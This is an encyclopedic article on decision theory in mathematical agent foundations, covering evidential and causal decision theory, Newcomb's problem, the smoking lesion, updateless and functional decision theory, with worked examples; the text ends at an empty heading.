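# Decision theory in mathematical agent foundations

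## Decision problems, expected utility and the two classical rules

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the consequences. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have worked on it for centuries. Researchers in mathematical agent foundations, a much younger field, seek an exact procedure that takes an agent's beliefs, preferences and options and returns a choice, with no step left to common sense. Wei Dai, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others began this work in online forums around 2009. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, then developed it alongside independent and academic researchers. Much of the work is motivated by cases where two older rules, evidential and causal decision theory, conflict, and by cases where both seem to go wrong.

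### What goes into a decision

An action is one of the options open to the agent. An observation is something the agent learns before acting. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, so "take the umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it" is a policy, while taking the umbrella this morning is an action. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before making any observation. Its utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In most of the examples below, utility can be measured in dollars.

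The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of $50 is worth $5 by this calculation. Under both classical rules, the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, but the rules use different probabilities to calculate it.

For a chess program the question hardly arises, because the board responds to the program's moves and holds no other information about it. The modeller simply writes down how likely each outcome is after each move. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider what happens when the world also contains a hidden state that influences both the agent's action and the outcome. The action is then a means of changing the world and, at the same time, a piece of evidence about it. Write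 s for the hidden state, a for the action, and u(a, s) for the utility the agent can expect from doing a in state s. Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores an action by

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

and causal decision theory (CDT) scores it by

U(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s).

The two rules differ only in the probability they use for each hidden state s. An EDT agent uses P(s | a), the probability it would assign to s if it learned that it had taken action a, while a CDT agent uses P(s), keeping its present probabilities for everything the action cannot cause. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, expresses the causal sum in terms of "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does.

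Statisticians describe the same contrast as one between conditioning and intervening. Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) represents a situation as a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from its causes. Conditioning on an action means looking only at cases where the equations produce that action. Intervening means deleting the action's equation and fixing its value in all the others, so that the action's causes do not change. EDT maximises expected utility conditional on the action, and CDT maximises expected utility under the intervention. Sjölander also complains, with some justice, that writers on decision theory seldom distinguish the agent's probabilities from the real frequencies. He adds a separate variable for the agent's model of the world. This lets us distinguish a bad rule from a good rule applied to false beliefs.

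### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which the two rules lead to different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, often called Omega in this literature, has already examined the agent and forecast the choice. Omega put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and that the forecasts are usually right.

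| | Omega forecast one box | Omega forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. For an EDT agent, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

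It would do so with a far weaker predictor. If R is the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing scores 1,000,000 × R and two-boxing scores 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − R). The first exceeds the second when 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, so R only has to be above 0.5005, slightly better than a coin toss. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks Nozick was wrong. Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) cites several philosophers who discuss the problem with a predictor that is right only 90% of the time.

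The CDT agent reasons from the fact that the boxes are already full or empty. Let p be its probability that the million is there. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so neither p nor Omega's accuracy affects the decision. This is a dominance argument, because one action does better than the other in every state of the world and the choice cannot affect which state holds. Nozick illustrated it with a friend who stands behind the opaque box and can see inside. Whatever the friend sees, the friend would want you to take both boxes.

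Philosophers have never agreed on whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of the 931 respondents favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. One-boxers point out that people who take one box tend to leave with a million dollars. Two-boxers reply that every one of those people would have received $1,000 more by taking both.

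### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

If Newcomb's problem were the only test, EDT might look like the better rule to many readers. The smoking lesion pulls the other way. Susan believes that smoking and lung cancer go together only because a certain lesion tends to cause both. Smoking itself does no harm in this story, and she enjoys it. Nearly everyone says that she should smoke. (Because smoking does cause cancer in real life, Everitt and colleagues prefer a version with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, and an agent deciding whether to stroke a kitten.)

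An example with made-up numbers shows how the two formulas can give different answers. Half the population has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke, and of the rest, 20% do. For simplicity, everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer has a utility of −10. By Bayes' rule, a smoker has the lesion with probability 0.8 and a non-smoker with probability 0.2. EDT therefore gives smoking an expected utility of 1 − 8 = −7 and abstaining −2, so Susan abstains if she follows EDT. CDT keeps the probability of the lesion at 0.5 for both actions, which gives −4 for smoking and −5 for abstaining, so she smokes if she follows CDT.

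Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells worked out in detail. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving. Susan can notice this craving (the "tickle") before she decides, and once she has taken it into account as evidence of the lesion, smoking gives her no further evidence. If her probability of having the lesion is now c, smoking scores 1 − 10c and abstaining scores −10c, so an EDT agent smokes as well.

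The tickle defence works only if the common cause acts through desires or beliefs that the agent can detect. Neal describes a variant in which everyone craves cigarettes equally and knows the medical facts, and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. No tickle comes before the choice, so an EDT agent should abstain. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher sympathetic to EDT, considers such a lesion absurd, since a realistic one would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. Neal responds by stipulating that everyone has heard of it. Eells objected that a lesion could not change which rule a rational person uses, to which Neal replies that people plainly do make mistakes about decision theory and persist in them for decades. Neal adds that an EDT agent in this variant would pay a small sum to find out whether it had the lesion and then smoke whatever the answer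 was, which is awkward for EDT.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, MIRI, 2014) makes the same point with a non-medical example, the Evidential Blackmail problem. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can read the agent's code and predict it perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then asks for $100 million, but sends the request only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The request explains this arrangement. On receiving it, an EDT agent reasons that paying means no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million, so it pays. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, and an agent that pays will receive the request 99.6%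 of the time. Its expected loss is $100.2 million, against $0.6 million for an agent that always refuses. The tickle defence does not help here, because the correlation comes from a prediction of the payment itself and there is no earlier craving for the agent to notice.

### Where the predictor's accuracy comes from

The discussion so far has specified how accurate Omega is without explaining how it achieves that accuracy. Neal argued in August 2026 that the right choice depends on Omega's method, and that CDT gives the right answer in each case once the method is clear.

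The first example is a predictor who sorts people into categories. Suppose 80% of the population belongs to a group in which 5% would take one box, and 20% to a group in which 55% would. A predictor who always forecasts each group's majority choice will be correct for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, the predictor can forecast one-boxing for everybody in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. The accuracy is then 77% for both, far above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT diverge. Such a predictor is feasible, though collecting the frequencies would be expensive and unscrupulous, because it would mean persuading a sample of people that they were facing the real problem when they were not.

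A further condition is that nothing the participant knows changes her probability that the forecast is correct, given her choice. If she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, her choice provides no extra information about the opaque box, and even EDT favours taking both boxes. Neal shows that the condition can hold, at least approximately, when participants know little enough about the categories.

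He concludes that one should take both boxes in these cases. As in the smoking lesion, common causes such as upbringing, reading or genes link the choice to the forecast, but here there are too many of them to picture. To make the same intuition apply, he adds an impersonal version, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for everyone, based on what most people in the population do. A participant who considers herself typical will treat her own choice as evidence of the majority's, so EDT still favours one box. But everyone in that population finds the same thing in the opaque box, so each two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than each one-boxer.

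Neal sees no way to predict with very high accuracy, say 99.99%, except by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail, which is far beyond present technology. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious, in which case a participant cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. One-boxing costs her $1,000 if she is real, but causes the predictor to put in the million if she is simulated. With even odds between the two, the expected value of one-boxing under CDT exceeds that of two-boxing by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. The CDT agent therefore takes one box if its simulated self cares what the real one receives, and both boxes otherwise.

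If the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, the best plan is to randomise, taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983. The expected gain over always one-boxing is eight cents. This gain is small, but it counts against the idea that the real and simulated participants must be treated as one person making one choice.

The argument about simulation follows from its premises, though it is open to doubt whether the simulation would be conscious and whether it would care about the real participant. The argument about categories is less secure because it assumes that an intuition about one case carries over to another. Ahmed rejects this step. Your act is evidence about the box before you learn which common cause is at work, but not afterwards, so he sees nothing inconsistent in choosing differently at the two times. Neal also restricts the standard problem to human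 beings. A program on a digital computer can be copied exactly and run in advance, which makes near-perfect prediction easy, and he leaves open whether the right choice for such a program is the same as for a person. Such programs are the case of most interest in agent foundations.

### Idealised agents inside their world

Researchers in this programme usually begin by assuming that the agent has unlimited or very large computing power. Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody could run the resulting procedure. They want it because someone who cannot say what the best decision would be, even in theory, is badly placed to design shortcuts for finding it in practice. They do not trust tests alone, and cite an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, set to produce an oscillating circuit, instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby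 computers.

The programme then drops the assumption that the agent is separate from the world it acts on, an assumption that makes most theories of choice tractable. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can model the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no fixed channels for input and output, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and modify herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

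The best-known mathematical model of an agent like Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, an environment containing another AIXI is therefore not among those that AIXI considers, so the usual guarantees of good performance do not apply.

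Both classical rules run into difficulty with Emmy. If she is a deterministic program and knows her own code well enough to work out what she will do, every other action has probability zero, and the conditional probabilities that EDT requires for those actions are zero divided by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action some chance. Soares and Fallenstein find this sort of repair unsatisfactory. Suppose an agent will take the best action only if cosmic rays scramble its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, it should conclude that it is damaged and pay to have itself reset, so the best action looks bad for a reason unrelated to its merits.

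CDT avoids the division by zero but needs a causal diagram in which the agent's action is a single node. It is unclear where to draw that node when the "action" is the joint behaviour of many transistors, some of which may overheat if the agent thinks too long. CDT also leaves out connections that are logical rather than causal. Suppose two identical deterministic programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, CDT assigns an expected utility of 2p to cooperation and 2p + 1 to defection. Both programs therefore defect and get 1 each, although their choices could never have differed.

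### Origins and the dispute over relevance

Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong in February 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. That August, Wei Dai proposed a theory there in the post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which opens with the remark that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own soon. The reader is asked to imagine being a program that has access to its source code S and a string X of all its memories and sensory data, and that must choose an output string Y. This proposal led to updateless decision theory, in which the agent follows whichever policy is best according to its prior. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory appeared in 2010. Its central idea is to choose as if one were setting the output of a computation, which he and Soares later developed into functional decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein made the case for the research to an academic audience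 in a 2014 technical report and a paper for a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant described decision theory as one of four connected problems of embedded agency.

People disagree about whether this work helps anyone understand real AI systems. In August 2025 Alex Altair wrote in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* that he found it hard even to imagine how experiments would bear on his work, since the powerful agents it concerns do not yet exist. A long anonymous reply objected that humans and current AI models do exist, and that a theory of agency that explains nothing about either gives little reason to trust its claims about future machines. The critic added that people remember the few pieces of elegant mathematics that turned out useful and forget the rest. Another commenter, aysja, answered that Turing machines, information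 theory and much of Galileo's physics began with thinking from first principles. The critic replied that such ideas deserved acceptance only after scientists had tested them. That seems right for physics but less so for Turing machines, whose basic theorems needed no experiment, and it is not yet clear which of the two a theory of agency will resemble. Some of the concepts have at least reached machine learning. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) cites *Embedded Agency* and defines a learning agent as an automaton that runs inside its environment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds agents that learn and discusses Newcomb's problem. Borrowing a concept is weaker evidence of its usefulness than a successful prediction about an existing system, which is what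 the critics are asking for.

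## Choosing a whole policy from the prior: updateless decision theory

EDT and CDT are updateful rules. An agent that follows either one revises its probabilities after each observation and then takes the action that looks best under the revised probabilities. Such an agent can later refuse an action that it would have chosen to commit to earlier. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this conflict by having the agent judge its responses by its prior, even after it has learned more.

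### Good plans that updateful agents abandon

Philosophers call this property dynamic consistency. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* defines it as the requirement that a plan be rational to choose in advance, supposing you were sure to follow it, exactly when it is rational to carry out at each point where you have to act. Three thought experiments show updateful agents violating this requirement.

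The oldest comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift into town in return for $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the hitchhiker is lying. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) puts the cost of being left to die at $1,000,000. Once in town, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying, so an agent that follows CDT or EDT keeps the money. It can foresee this in the desert, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost certainly leaves without it. If the driver judges honest and dishonest promises equally well, an agent that would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and one that would not pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

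Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem works in much the same way. The agent can see into both boxes before it chooses, so it knows what Omega forecast. Authors differ on what the forecast is about. Yudkowsky and Soares have Omega put $1,000,000 in the large box if it expects the agent to leave the small one behind on seeing the large box full. Others have Omega ask what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty. A policy must cover both sights, so there are four policies. If Omega is right 99% of the time, their expected winnings are:

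| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Forecast about a full box | Forecast about an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Leave the small box | Take both | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Updateful agents take both boxes whatever they see, because by then taking the small box simply adds $1,000. In the full-box version, they would do better to leave the small box when the large one is full. In the empty-box version, the best policy is to leave the small box even when the large one is empty, so on the rare occasions when Omega errs, the agent turns down $1,000 and gets nothing.

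Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the full-box version is equivalent to the hitchhiker's problem. In each, another party provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if it expects the agent to give up $1,000 afterward. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to how the stories are told, since cheating a rescuer feels like a betrayal and leaving cash in a box feels like a waste. They also point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in the transparent problem to avoid learning whether the large box is full. This conflicts with the general view among economists that a rational agent should never expect free information to make it worse off.

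The third case is counterfactual mugging. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a version with small stakes. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands heads, an updateful agent sees only the loss of $10 and refuses.

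*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the problem with stakes of $100 and $10,000, which give a policy of paying an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. Nesov specified that the agent hears of the game only after the toss and will never meet Omega again, so it has had no chance to sign a contract that would punish it for refusing and has no reputation to protect.

### UDT 1.0

In Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the program S that turns an input X into an output Y also carries a list of programs P₁, P₂, … that might describe the world, and a utility function over their execution histories E₁, E₂, …, meaning complete records of how they run. Some of these programs call S as a subroutine. Others contain a different piece of code that always gives the same output as S. For each possible Y, S estimates how the world programs would run if it returned Y on input X. It then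 picks the output with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …),

where the sum runs over possible sets of histories and P_Y is the probability of each set if S returns Y. Dai assigns the estimates to a "mathematical intuition" module and leaves open how it would work.

At no stage does S throw out the worlds that conflict with X. The input tells S which of its outputs it is choosing, and the prior supplies the weights. Demski and colleagues write the rule, now known as UDT 1.0, as

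π\*(o) = argmaxₐ E_p(u | π\*(o) = a).

Here o is the observation, a is an available action, u is utility, p is the prior and π\* is the agent's own policy. "Argmax" means the action that makes the expression largest. An EDT agent would also condition on having observed o, but UDT 1.0 does not. The definition looks circular because π\* appears on both sides. Demski and colleagues resolve this with quines, programs that can construct their own source code and so can refer to themselves.

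Dai wrote counterfactual mugging out as a short program, using Nesov's stakes. If S returns "give $100" on heads, the agent loses $100 in the heads world and is more likely to get $10,000 in the tails world. If giving raises the probability of the favourable forecast by d, the expected gain is ½ × $10,000 × d − ½ × $100. This is positive whenever d is above 0.01, so Omega only has to predict slightly better than guesswork. If the agent would give $10 and could receive $100, d has to exceed 0.1.

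### The red and green buttons, and UDT 1.1

UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, so an agent using it can fail to coordinate related choices. Demski and colleagues imagine an experimenter who offers the agent a red button and a green button. After the first press, the experimenter erases the agent's memory of it, announces the second round, and offers the buttons again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. It knows these payoffs in both rounds.

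Let q be the prior probability that the agent presses green in the other round, and suppose that its choice in this round does not change q. Green is then worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so green is better only if q is above one third. An agent that starts with q below one third in both rounds will press red twice and collect $5. It was right to expect that it would press red, and neither press was a mistake given that expectation. If the experimenter had not said which round it was, the two observations would have been identical, so a single response would have covered both rounds and UDT 1.0 would have chosen green.

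Dai noticed this kind of failure and published a correction in February 2010. Under UDT 1.1 the agent compares whole policies:

π\* = argmax_π E_p(u | π\* = π).

McAllister (2011) presents the procedure as an algorithm in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before looking at its input, the agent computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs and selects the best, f\*. When input X arrives, it returns f\*(X). In the button problem, the four mappings are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, so the agent presses green both times, whatever it previously believed about its own habits.

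In Dai's example, Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B. Each copy gets $10 if the choices differ. Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 must consider what choosing A implies about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry both always fail. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then A and B look equally good to each copy, and both may settle on A. Under UDT 1.1, each copy compares the four mappings from copy number to choice and sees that two succeed. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way, and each makes the choice assigned to its number. The method works because the copies share a program, a prior and a utility function, so it offers no similar help to two agents with different code and different aims.

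Choosing a whole policy also takes a lot of computation. With two actions and 20 possible observations, there are more than a million policies to compare. Demski and colleagues think it unrealistic that a powerful agent could settle every response in one large computation, since it will have to do new thinking when it meets a new situation. They prefer to work with UDT 1.0 and assume that the agent faces no coordination traps like the two buttons. This is a strong assumption, because an agent that deals with copies or predictions of itself will meet such traps often.

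### Keeping a secret

Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that does not need Omega, which many readers find too far-fetched to count as evidence. Alice receives a card, High or Low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants p to be small. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High. If Bob actually believes the card is High with probability b, his expected loss is (1 − b)p² + b(1 − p)². This is smallest at p = b, so he does best to be honest.

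Alice plays only once, and her card is Low. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, so an updateful Alice shows it. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, and he knows that she would show a Low card. When she hides a card, he concludes that it is High and says 1, which costs her a dollar. Her average loss over the two cards is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob learns nothing and always says ½, and she loses 25 cents whichever card she holds.

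An updateless Alice hides the Low card. This loses her 25 cents when the card is Low but saves her 75 cents when it is High. Showing Low cards only some of the time does not help either. If she shows them with probability r, and Bob knows r, her average loss is 1/(2(2 − r)) dollars, which rises steadily from 25 cents at r = 0 to 50 cents at r = 1.

Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. In both, the agent accepts a loss in the case it knows to be real in order to do better in a case that did not happen. The card game is more persuasive because it only requires Bob to understand how Alice plays. People follow a similar policy when they decline to answer a question even though the truth would reflect well on them, so that their silence on other occasions reveals nothing. However, they usually expect to face more than one question.

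### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

UDT still lets agents respond to what they observe, since a policy can prescribe a different action for every observation. In most ordinary situations, it recommends the same action as an updateful rule.

Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Suppose the first ball is red and the agent now says x. Half of all possible orders begin with a red ball, and only in those does this output count. Its contribution to the expected score is

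½ × [4/9 · log x + 5/9 · log(1 − x)],

which is largest at x = 4/9, the answer that Bayes' rule gives. The agent never reduced the probability of the other orders to zero. It could ignore them because nothing in them depends on what it says after a red ball.

Demski and colleagues state the general condition. Let φ stand for the agent's taking a certain action in response to what it has observed, and let o range over a set of observations of which exactly one will occur. Then

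E_p(u | φ) = Σₒ p(o | φ) · E_p(u | φ, o).

Suppose the agent has observed o₁. If φ has a negligible effect on the expected utility of the other branches and on the probability of any branch, then E_p(u | φ, o₁) is the only part of the sum that depends on the choice. Maximising the sum is then equivalent to maximising that term, which is what an updateful agent does.

The three opening problems violate this condition in different ways. The hitchhiker's readiness to pay changes the probability of reaching town. In transparent Newcomb, the agent's response to a full box likewise affects how likely it is to see one. In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent would do, but paying on heads raises the value of the tails branch from $0 to $100. Hiding a Low card similarly improves the High branch without changing the odds of the cards.

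A variant with a coin of unknown bias shows how much the details can matter. Every bias is equally likely, and Omega tosses the coin a few times in front of the agent before the toss that counts. Demski and colleagues distinguish two versions.

In Version A, Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after the particular demonstration it saw. Let h be the probability of heads given that demonstration. A policy of paying in that case has an expected value of 100(1 − h) − 10h, so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the probability of another head after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After eight heads in a row, h is 9/10 and the agent should still pay. After nine, h is exactly 10/11 and the two choices are worth the same. After ten, h is 11/12 and the agent should refuse.

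In Version B, Omega pays out on tails with a probability equal to the agent's probability of paying on heads, averaged over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen. Let w be the probability of one particular demonstration, given that the final toss is heads. Agreeing to pay after that demonstration has an expected cost of ½ × w × $10 and an expected payout of ½ × w × $100. The net gain of $45 × w is positive even if the demonstration was a hundred heads in a row, so the agent should pay whatever the demonstration showed, and treat the last toss as fair.

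So UDT 1.1 uses the demonstration exactly when Omega's reasoning does. Demski and colleagues would like an agent that is unsure of mathematical facts to behave the same way, for example in a mugging decided by a hard calculation instead of a coin. They do not yet know how to define an observation for such an agent.

### Paying when the coin has already landed

The main objection to UDT is that once the coin has landed heads, the $100 will never arrive and the payment makes nobody better off. Demski and colleagues compare UDT to a utilitarian who maximises the total welfare of the agent's possible selves. The agent can then be seen as paying on behalf of another version of itself, but that version is merely possible. Nesov even stipulated that the coin is deterministic, so that if quantum mechanics describes many real branches of the universe, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them.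 Commenters on Nesov's post objected that once Omega has tossed the coin and will never return, the agent has nothing left to win.

The usual reply appeals to commitment. One commenter asked readers to imagine the other outcome, in which Omega says that it would have given you $10,000 but predicted that you would refuse to pay. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. The two outcomes were equally likely, so you should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when asked. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that if it is rational to bind yourself to an action, it should also be rational to act predictably as though you had, without the expense and foresight that real binding requires. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that an agent cannot make all its commitments at the start of its life because it cannot think through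 every possible one at once, so it has to make some retroactively, after it has had time to see their value.

This reply establishes that it is good to be an agent that will pay, which few objectors deny. They deny that an act must be rational because the disposition behind it was worth having. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice in transparent Newcomb, even though most of the people who irrationally take one box leave with a million dollars. A forum post, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, suggests a compromise that keeps the updateless recommendations but presents them as cooperation with your past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. That may make them easier to accept, but it doesn't explain why someone should cooperate with a past self when doing so leaves them worse off.

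Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that agents that act this way get more utility on average. The strength of this argument depends on the case. If equal numbers of payers and refusers set out across the desert, the payers who reach town will outnumber the refusers who do by 99 to 1, and each of them will be far better off than the refusers left behind. In counterfactual mugging, among the agents Omega asks for money, every payer ends up $10 poorer than every refuser. The payers do better on average only if we include those for whom the coin landed tails. A reader could therefore consistently pay the driver and refuse Omega.

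Another commenter tried to make the payment look natural with a story about a lottery in which only two $100 tickets remain, one of them worth $10,000. While you are out, your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Bob wants his $100 back. Many people would pay him, but other commenters pointed out that you have a continuing friendship with Bob and want him to do such favours again. The story also lacks the central feature of Nesov's problem, which is that the prize depends on your willingness to pay after a loss.

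An updateful agent might have a reason to pay if Omega makes its forecasts by running conscious simulations, as Neal supposed for Newcomb's problem. An agent that hears the request may then be the simulated one, in a world where the coin landed tails, and agreeing to pay will earn the real agent $100. If the agent is equally likely to be real or simulated, and cares about the real agent as much as about itself, paying is again worth $45 in expectation. This defence depends on Omega's use of simulations, so it gives Alice no reason to hide her card, because Bob can predict her choice without simulating her.

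Another objection is that, even if the prior should govern the choice, the right choice depends on what the prior contains. Suppose there might also be a being called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the prior puts probability p on meeting No-mega and 1 − p on playing Omega's game, paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33. One commenter answered that an opposite being, which rewards payers, is about as likely as No-mega, so the two roughly cancel. That may be right, but an updateless agent cannot dismiss No-mega merely because it has met Omega instead. The probabilities its prior gives to worlds it knows it is not in still affect what it does, so the choice of prior matters far more than it does for an updateful agent. Demski and Garrabrant add that the theory makes sense only if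 the earlier self could foresee every situation, whereas a realistic agent keeps thinking of possibilities that were missing from its prior.

### Resolute choice and earlier proposals

Philosophers had already been working on similar ideas. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), contrasted two ways of handling a plan you expect to want to abandon. A sophisticated chooser predicts which plans it will carry out and picks the best of those. The CDT agent in the desert does this, finds that it will not pay, and has no good plan left. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it, even at points where it would choose differently if starting afresh.

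Resolute choice saves the hitchhiker, who made a plan in the desert. It less clearly applies to Nesov's problem, where the agent first hears of the game after losing it and so has no earlier plan to keep. UDT doesn't need an earlier plan, because the agent works out now which policy its prior would have favoured and follows it.

David Gauthier's proposal in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) is more restrictive. He argued that it is rational to continue a course of action only if you can still expect to do better by continuing than you would have done had you never adopted it. The hitchhiker passes this test on reaching town, because being alive and $1,000 poorer is much better than being left in the desert. The agent that has just lost Omega's toss fails it, because without the policy of paying it would have kept its $10. The test also rules out carrying out a threat that has failed to deter,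 since doing so would leave the threatener worse off than if it had made no threat. UDT can recommend both paying Omega and carrying out the threat, if the policy looked good enough in advance. Gauthier's test therefore gives a principled way to pay the driver and refuse Omega, but an agent that follows it gives up the $45 that a policy of paying Omega was expected to earn before the toss.

Christopher Meacham came closest to UDT 1.1. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), he proposed that an agent should follow the complete strategy with the highest expected utility under its prior. Under this rule, the agent pays in counterfactual mugging. The rule can use either causal or evidential expected utility, and the two versions differ if Omega makes its forecast before the agent exists. The causal version then ignores the benefit of being predictable, because the agent's strategy cannot cause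 the forecast, while the evidential version still counts it. Dai's version also counts this benefit, because the forecast and the choice both depend on what S returns.

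## Treating a choice as the output of a function: functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from the idea that a forecast and a choice can both depend on one function's output. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an action. It asks which output would lead to the best outcome, considering everything that computes the function, including a predictor's mind.

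### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If you see one display 7336, you can be nearly sure the other does too, although no signal passes between them and their designs may differ. When two physical systems compute the same function, they say that the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. A calculator built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently would also display 7336, so the agreement doesn't require a common cause such as the machines' shared origin in human history.

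Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who copies down what a calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone does not count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. An imperfect model weakens the connection without removing it, as an occasional malfunction in the calculator would. The lesion in the smoking problem is more like the pink casing, because it does not compute the agent's decision.

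The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike, and so cannot both take one box and smoke. Yudkowsky replied in his 2010 paper on timeless decision theory that the problems differ even by the standards of CDT. A CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it were offered before the forecast, because the commitment would make the million more likely. It would refuse a binding commitment to give up smoking, offered before any cancer spreads, because the commitment would do nothing for its health.

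### The procedure

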